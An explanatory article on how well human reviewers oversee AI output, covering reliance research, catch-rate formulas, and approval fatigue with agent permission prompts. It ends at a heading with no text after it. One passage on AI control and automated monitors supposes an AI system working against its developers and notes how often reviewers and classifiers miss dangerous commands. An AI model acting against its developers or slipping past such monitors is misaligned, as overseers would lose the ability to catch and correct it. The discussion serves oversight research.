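# What research on appropriate reliance implies for human oversight of more capable AI

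## Where oversight plans depend on human review

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system produces or does and step in when it goes wrong. Developers, regulators and companies that use AI all rely on it. In its most common form, a person reads an answer, a piece of code or a proposed action, then accepts or rejects it. Many experiments by psychologists and computer scientists have found that people often accept wrong output, and that explanations from the AI rarely improve their decisions. It is therefore unclear how well safety plans will work if they depend on people to catch errors.

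Oversight plans depend on human review at different points. A radiologist who reads an AI's report on one scan and a programmer who approves an AI's fiftieth command of the afternoon are both "humans in the loop", people whose input an automated process needs before it can continue. But they have to notice quite different things. Anyone judging an oversight plan therefore has to start by finding the human step and asking what the person there must be able to notice.

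### Appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance

The reviewer is the person who judges an AI output in an oversight process. The output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

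Lawyers who ask a chatbot for precedents can rely on it too much or too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case of overreliance, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A lawyer who rejects a genuine and useful case because it came from a chatbot makes the opposite mistake, underreliance. Appropriate reliance means keeping the real cases and striking the invented ones.

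Appropriate reliance requires both accepting an AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A lawyer who rejects every citation from a chatbot will never file a fake one but gets no benefit from using it, while a lawyer who accepts every citation will appear to do excellent work only as long as the chatbot is right.

The table simplifies real cases. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, the output of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can be partly right, or a matter of opinion. Acceptance is also an imprecise measure of reliance, because a reviewer may accept an answer after reaching the same one independently. Some experimenters therefore record the person's own answer first and then count how often people switch to the AI's.

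### Origins in research on automation

These ideas predate chatbots and come from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms. *Trust in automation* (2004), a much-used review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had already named these two failures misuse and disuse in 1997, and they are the same as overreliance and underreliance.

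Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and trust does not always determine reliance. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, and presumably a reviewer may distrust a system but approve its output because the queue is long. A survey in which reviewers report healthy scepticism is therefore weak evidence of what they will do. The review's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", so a vendor's report that users trust its product more does not show that their trust is appropriate.

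The same review reports that people tended to miss the failures of highly reliable automation when they had to monitor it alongside other tasks, but detected almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Some of the same researchers later repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and rarer faults, and got the same result. The finding bears directly on AI because most people who review AI output are at the same time doing the job they are using the AI for.

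*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, follows Mosier and colleagues in defining automation bias as the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information ...". This bias produces omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows automated advice that is wrong.

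*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how correct and incorrect alerts affected prescribing errors. 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system that sometimes gave correct alerts, sometimes incorrect ones and sometimes none. In the simpler scenarios, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38.3% compared with no alerts, while incorrect alerts increased them by 33.3%. The rate of commission errors, in which students accepted a false alert, was 65.8%. These results are what one would expect if the students relied on the system for part of the checking.

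Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build trust in the system, so these figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. They still show that specialists can set aside judgements they are capable of making.

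### The steps that need a person's verdict

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, think nearly every part of AI safety work involves human judgement. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that it enters at every stage of alignment training, the part of development meant to make an AI behave as people want. People curate the data, supply the preferences the model learns from, audit the resulting system and oversee it in use. Someone reading an oversight plan will find it more useful to sort its human steps by which of five kinds of verdict a person has to give.

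**Labels used in training.** Human raters compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model on those ratings. Raters have to notice which output is better, rather than more polished or more agreeable, and sometimes they can't. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, while consistent ones become part of what the model learns. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several consistent mistakes, such as anchoring on a number and ending a search too early. For research tasks that are both vague and hard to supervise, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) claims that human approval does not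 indicate correctness at all.

**Approving a single output** is the step closest to the experiments. A doctor reads one draft report, or a programmer reads one function, and has to notice both what is false and what is missing. Older AI systems gave a prediction or a risk score to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that long text or code often has no single correct answer to check against. It also cites studies in which users took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, although a citation can look correct even when the court case it names is invented.

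An AI agent that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands, may stop to ask the user to approve an action. The user then has to foresee the action's consequences, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed for this may lie outside the action. For example, uploading a file is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it ten steps earlier. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver must keep track of the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier actions, which is a lot to remember while working on something else.

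The prompt itself may not help the user judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains if approved. Of the 290 reports in that study, 105 involved a failure at the user's end. Of these, 80 involved users who had let actions through without a prompt, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt (some reports had both problems).

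The most direct numbers come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, which alone proves little because most of the prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swap one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

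Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a careful engineer guarding a live database may well do better than 13.6%, but closing a gap that large would take a great deal of care. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people do seem to push back more when they can judge what they are shown.

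*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. It describes platforms moving towards letting users review whole plans and edit proposed actions, and towards flagging irreversible actions. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so a drop in manual approvals does not necessarily mean less oversight.

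**Cases that an automated monitor escalates.** Some plans have software monitor everything and send only suspicious cases to a person. This is common in AI control, a field that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. UK AISI expects that any costly response to an automated alarm will eventually need human confirmation. The person has to tell real alarms from false ones, often by reading unfamiliar code, possibly with sensitive parts removed. Paying attention is hard when nearly every case is fine.

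Omission errors also limit human review, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged cases cannot catch what the monitor misses. Showing the reviewer every case might not fix this. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were, if anything, harder for people to catch too. The product still falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

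**Checks on AI raters.** Developers can also have one AI grade another's output, with people checking the grader. *Human AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, defends a continuing human role. Bridgers explains in a reply to a reader that somebody still has to find out whether the AI has learned human values well enough to predict people's verdicts. A person doing this has to notice patterns across many verdicts, such as consistent leniency toward one kind of bad answer, because no single verdict will reveal them. Even a hundred approvals are weak evidence if they all come from raters that miss the same errors, which is one version of a problem that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls aggregating correlated evidence.

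### Other reasons to keep people involved

Human reviewers are there for more than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several roles besides correcting error and bias. A person may make a system more resilient when it breaks down, help to justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or take responsibility for the result.

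The experiments on reliance bear mainly on the corrective roles. They have much less to tell us about whose values an AI should follow, where the person's answer is part of what makes an outcome right. *Human AI complementarity* imagines people deliberating over a series of questions, an AI drafting a constitution for itself from their answers, and the people then criticising the draft. An AI that beats everyone at mathematics would still need the answers. (The last stage is a review task again, and a reviewer could miss something in the draft as easily as in any other document.)

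Another argument for human review concerns responsibility. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that people have a capacity for moral responsibility that machines lack, and that giving people a prominent place keeps the chain of responsibility intact. This argument doesn't require the person to be good at spotting errors, but it does require them to have some real power over the outcome. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts and would miss most of the dangerous ones could easily be blamed for harm they did little to prevent.

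Some plans also rely on a person's authority to stop a system. A stop button works whether or not that person is good at spotting mistakes, but someone has to know when to press it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. The evidence on how well people catch errors therefore also applies to plans that justify human involvement on grounds of accountability or emergency control. Such plans must still explain how the person will find out that something is wrong. The duty of human oversight in the European Union's AI Act has the same problem.

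### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

All five steps get harder as AI output moves beyond the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, a second AI might assist the rater, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

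These methods do not remove the reliance problem, because a rater with an AI assistant must decide when to believe it. UK AISI lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore the assistant's help or follow it slavishly. Bridgers and colleagues ask how AI can improve human reasoning without under- or over-reliance, and they refer AI safety researchers to work in psychology and human-computer interaction.

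Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- judgement that is biased or shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are open to dispute
- attention that runs out, and a ceiling on how much anyone can review
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, trouble working out what would have happened otherwise
- expertise-limited verification, where the reviewer does not know enough to check the answer

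They call for a research programme on all five, and the remedies are likely to differ considerably. Limited attention is the obvious problem when people approve an agent's commands, and fewer, better prompts might help. Contested values matter most for training labels, where two careful raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Weak counterfactual reasoning is a problem for anyone who must predict what a command will do. Expertise-limited verification can be a problem at any step, because even a rested reviewer with a short queue may not know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

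## Calculating what a human reviewer adds

Once the human step in a plan is clear, the next task is to calculate how much the reviewer improves on the AI alone. Comparing average accuracy with and without the reviewer can be badly misleading, because a reviewer who catches every AI error can end up with the same average as one who catches none.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) presents a case in which, in essence, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. One reviewer rejects all 30 wrong answers but also 40 of the right ones. Another rejects only ten answers, all of them right. Both reviewers finish with 60 correct decisions.

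If the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer, anything that makes the reviewer agree with it more often, including blind trust, will also raise average accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that it is naive to call that meaningful oversight. Accuracy is still the most common measure. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. That figure alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

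### The gain over accepting everything

The basic calculation needs three numbers:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right.
- *q₀* is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs on which the reviewer reaches the right verdict.
- *q₁* is the reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right. The remainder, 1 − *q₁*, is the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes.

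The reviewer has to beat the deference baseline, which is the accuracy reached by accepting every output without review. That is simply *a*. If the reviewer's verdict is final, accuracy after review is *a·q₁* + (1 − *a*)*q₀*, and subtracting *a* leaves

gain = (1 − *a*)*q₀* − *a*(1 − *q₁*)

The first term counts the errors the reviewer catches and the second counts the right outputs the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if the first is larger. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even false override rate:

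*q₀*(1 − *a*)/*a*

A reviewer who spoils a larger share of right outputs than this makes the average worse.

A reviewer who rejects an AI's yes-or-no answers at random will reject right and wrong ones at the same rate. Since a useful AI is right more than half the time, most of those rejections will be mistakes, and accuracy will fall. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts 70% of a 70%-accurate AI's answers at random will be right 58% of the time. Even a skilled reviewer can't improve on the AI if they reject too many answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who rejects more than 20% of its answers can't beat it, because fewer than half of those rejections can be correct.

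### A worked example

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides measured rates for these formulas. The study compared human and AI answers to 3,957 safety-relevant questions, chosen partly because they were hard for AI models. The AI, Claude Sonnet, answered 65.3% of them correctly. Some people answered without help, while others saw up to three of the AI's top-ranked answers, each with a short rationale. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 outputs, of which the AI gets 653 right and 347 wrong.

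| Per 1,000 outputs | No help | Ranked candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 127 | 71 |
| AI errors missed | 220 | 276 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 155 | 108 |
| Catch rate (*q₀*) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| False override rate (1 − *q₁*) | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| Break-even false override rate | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy after review | 62.5% | 61.7% |

People who saw the candidate answers caught 56 fewer errors per 1,000 outputs, a drop of 44%. They also changed 47 fewer right outputs to wrong ones. These two effects nearly cancel in the average, so the last row shows almost no difference.

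Neither group beats the AI alone. Without help, people wrongly override 23.8% of the AI's correct outputs, and they would only break even with the AI at 19.5%. The false override rate is lower with candidate answers, but the break-even rate is lower still, because people catch fewer AI errors to offset their own mistakes.

Each human answer behind these rates is the most common answer among three raters, so a lone reviewer may do worse. The people without help never saw the AI's answer, so a "catch" in their column means that they got a question right that the AI got wrong, not that they rejected its answer. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

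### Break-even rates for more accurate AI

The break-even false override rate falls quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. If the catch rate stays at 36.7% and the AI's accuracy rises to 90%, the AI makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches about 37. To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 37 of the 900 correct outputs, a false override rate below about 4.1%. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes only ten errors, the reviewer catches fewer than four, and the break-even rate is 0.37%, or roughly one correct output in 270.

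If a reviewer still changed 23.8% of correct outputs to wrong ones, review would reduce a 99%-accurate AI's accuracy to about 76%. Real reviewers would probably override a better AI less often. But the catch rate may also fall as errors become rare, which would lower the break-even rate further.

### When a missed error costs more than a false override

The calculation so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in safety work they seldom are. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives a medical reason for worrying more about overreliance. A health worker who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while erring on the side of caution is usually safe.

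Suppose a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false override. Review then pays if

*k*(1 − *a*)*q₀* > *a*(1 − *q₁*)

so the break-even false override rate is *k* times as high as before. Put another way, *k* has to be larger than the number of right outputs the reviewer spoils for each error caught. In the worked example that number is about 1.2 without help and 1.5 with candidate answers. An organisation that considers a missed error twice as bad as a false override should therefore prefer either group to no review at all, even though both lower average accuracy. It should also prefer the group without help, which catches more.

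The required *k* is much larger when errors are rare. Suppose a programming agent's user must approve each command, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The user catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study, and wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 commands, the user stops about 14 dangerous ones and needlessly blocks about 3,000. The share of correct verdicts falls from 99.9% without review to 96.9% with it. Review is still worthwhile if letting a dangerous command through does more than about 220 times as much harm as a needless block. A command that wipes a customer database easily meets that threshold, but one that deletes a file with a backup probably doesn't. Even when review is worthwhile, it can be far from safe, since about 86 of the 100 dangerous commands still go through.

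A false override, in which the reviewer overrules a correct AI, can do more harm than accepting an AI error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on when an AI should hand a case to a person, weights an AI error according to what the AI predicted, treating a wrong "yes" as a false alarm and a wrong "no" as a miss. The same reasoning applies to the reviewer's errors. A radiologist who overrules an AI's correct finding of a tumour misses the tumour, which may be the worst possible mistake. It is therefore safer to calculate what the reviewer adds separately for the AI's positive and negative findings.

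Reviewing also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for deciding whether to check a single item. Let *q* be the probability that the item is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the item is still wrong afterwards. Accepting it costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*, so review is better when

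*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a wrong invoice total costs $200, a check costs $4, and 3% of totals are still wrong after checking. Then a total is worth checking only if it is less than 95% likely to be right. If an error cost $20, the threshold would drop to 77%. Using the same confidence cut-off for every kind of item therefore wastes effort on some and lets expensive errors through on others.

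Reviewers can also trade one kind of mistake for the other. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem. A reviewer who rejects outputs on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that, in signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can detect it, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A reviewer therefore has reason to demand more evidence before rejecting an output when errors are rare, and less when missed errors would do serious harm. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious lowers the threshold for rejection but doesn't improve their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

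### The oracle ceiling

The formulas above assume that the reviewer's verdict always stands. A better arrangement might use the person's answer in some cases and the AI's in others. The most that any such arrangement could achieve is the oracle ceiling, the accuracy of an imaginary judge who always picks whichever source is right. This judge fails only when both are wrong, so the ceiling is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*q₀*

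In the worked example, the AI is right in 65.3% of cases, and people without help are right in another 12.7% where the AI is wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either has it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy. That would be complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. With such perfect choices, the gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the share of cases where only the person is right (12.7% here) and the share where only the AI is right (15.5%).

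The ceiling depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same question. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of questions, and the ceiling would have been 87%. In fact, both were wrong on 22%. With candidate answers, both were wrong on about 28%, and the ceiling fell to 72.4%. A person who makes exactly the same mistakes as the AI can't improve its accuracy, however good that person is on average.

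Nobody can reach the ceiling, because that would require knowing who is right in every case. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues propose a fairer target. Their ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, but doesn't know the truth. They applied this standard to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. The ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so improving the human reviewers or the interface could not have helped much. This comparison is worth making before spending money on training reviewers.

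### Measuring reliance on its own

Catch rates and false override rates describe final verdicts, and they can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. To find that out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record people's answers both before and after they see the AI's advice. They use two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
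- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

The researchers tested the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time by design. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6%, meaning they ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning they gave up a right answer in 28% of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

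The two measures can move in opposite directions, which a single score for reliance would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so people followed more of the AI's correct advice and more of its incorrect advice.

High self-reliance doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, because it leaves out the AI errors that the person would have made too. In the worked example, people working without help had the right answer for only 36.7% of the cases the AI got wrong. Even if they had kept all those right answers after seeing the AI's, they would have caught only 36.7% of its errors, unless something in its output had alerted them to others.

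Both measures need a first answer from the person, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include one. Asking for a first answer may also change the result, because people can become attached to it.

A person's rates also depend on the situation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they started out right, but the rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

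### When deferring to the AI is rational

If an AI is right more often than its reviewer, and its errors look no different from its successes, then accepting everything it produces is the most accurate policy, so it may seem unfair to fault the reviewer for doing that. Schemmer and colleagues agree that people should always follow the AI in that situation. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is more cautious. It argues against blind deference, partly because the system may have hidden errors or biases, and proposes that people use their total evidence to decide when to defer.

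Deferring can even be rational for a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a right decision earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and thinking independently costs effort. Rearranging its condition shows that the person does best to accept the AI's answer unless

own accuracy − AI accuracy > effort cost / (reward + penalty)

If a reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for the effort of thinking, they must be more than ten percentage points more accurate than the AI before thinking is worthwhile. These are the reviewer's own gains and losses, so if a missed error harms someone else, a sensible reviewer may approve much that the organisation would have wanted checked.

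Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was a good bet at the time. A reviewer who accepts everything from a 99%-accurate AI, with no way to spot the 1% that is wrong, has followed a good strategy but has a catch rate of zero. A safety plan that counts on that reviewer to catch errors will fail.

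Reliance and decision quality need separate measurements. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes the two, which leads to contradictions. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the team's losses came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like relying on it too much.

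They solve this by defining reliance simply as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then split the shortfall from their ideal decision-maker into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.

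Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, because they lacked a way to tell which of its answers were wrong.

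## Checking whether explanations and confidence displays help reviewers catch errors

To catch an AI's errors, a reviewer needs a way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Developers usually offer explanations, confidence displays or both. An explanation gives reasons for an answer, such as highlighted words in a document or a paragraph of argument. A confidence display shows the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In theory, a weak argument or a low score should make the reviewer check the answer again.

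If explanations and confidence displays work, the catch rate should rise without a large increase in false overrides. Many experiments report only average accuracy, but enough report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers to give a fairly clear picture. Explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. Confidence scores are somewhat better at helping people doubt the right cases, but this has seldom led to better decisions. There are exceptions to these patterns, including a large one.

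### Early experiments on confidence scores and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers based each guess on eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation. Depending on their group, they then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, both or neither, and decided whether to keep their own guess or use the AI's.

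Workers who saw the confidence score used it sensibly. They switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. Workers who didn't see the score switched at about the same rate regardless of the AI's confidence.

The score still made no significant difference to accuracy, because the workers had no better answers to substitute for the predictions it marked as doubtful. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate party is right in most disagreements. On average, the workers' best policy was therefore to follow the AI even when it was only 55% confident.

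Zhang and colleagues split their results by the AI's confidence rather than by whether it was right, so they don't report how often people caught its errors. They also tested charts that showed how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The charts had no visible effect on when people switched, but only nine people saw them, so this is very weak evidence either way.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, adapted the same task for 112 people and got a better result. Confidence information alone improved accuracy, while explanations mainly improved people's understanding of the model. The choice of cases may explain the difference. Papantonis and Belle used equal numbers of cases from each combination of high and low human and AI confidence, so in a quarter of the cases people tended to be confident while the AI's confidence was low. In the earlier experiment, cases that were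 hard for the AI were usually hard for people too.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was a much larger test of explanations, and Guo and colleagues later reanalysed its law school questions. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one of those studies, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%, so even blind trust in the AI would have raised accuracy.

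Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument. People wrote or selected some of these explanations, in case the AI's own were not good enough.

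People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages did not show. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people did about 5% better with an explanation than without one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to be wary of it.

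Of the participants' comments that the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 described using the highlights to skim the text faster.

In the same experiment, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 answers with lower confidence scores. A low score was therefore a good reason to look closely, but 18 of those 25 answers were still right, and the eighth mistake was in the higher-confidence half. The researchers had to correct the AI's raw scores before showing them because they were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence didn't match how often the AI was right. Every assisted group saw the score, so the experiment can't show how much the score itself contributed.

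### Pooled evidence

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

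| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people are better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI is better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row matters most for oversight of strong AI, because the AI working alone performs as well as a reviewer who accepts all of its outputs. In these experiments, when the AI was better than the people, involving a person usually made the results worse than accepting every output. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

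One experiment in the collection shows the same pattern across two tasks with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%). On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

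Whether an experiment included explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to these results. This is a fairly weak test, since the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Their results varied so much that the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's advice. The review covered 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants. On average, explanations improved task performance only slightly. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which inputs had mattered, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that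 could distort the results, also reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller than the average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed all 74 papers in the Vaccaro collection and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

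In experiments that offered explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

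That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback alone, so something else about those studies could explain it. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, and explanations still added no benefit beyond the confidence score.

All three analyses are consistent with explanations adding little when people simply read them and decide, but they disagree about what to do next. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into explanations and confidence scores and more into how to divide the work. Berger and colleagues think the experiments have underestimated what people and AI can achieve together, because participants had so little chance to learn.

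Whether reviewers find out about their mistakes matters a lot for an oversight plan. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands may later learn of a disaster but not of a subtle mistake, and a rater who labels training data may never get any feedback. Many reviewers therefore work in conditions like those in the experiments with discouraging results. But none of the three analyses pools catch rates, so they don't show how many more errors reviewers would catch if they got feedback.

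### Explanations written by language models

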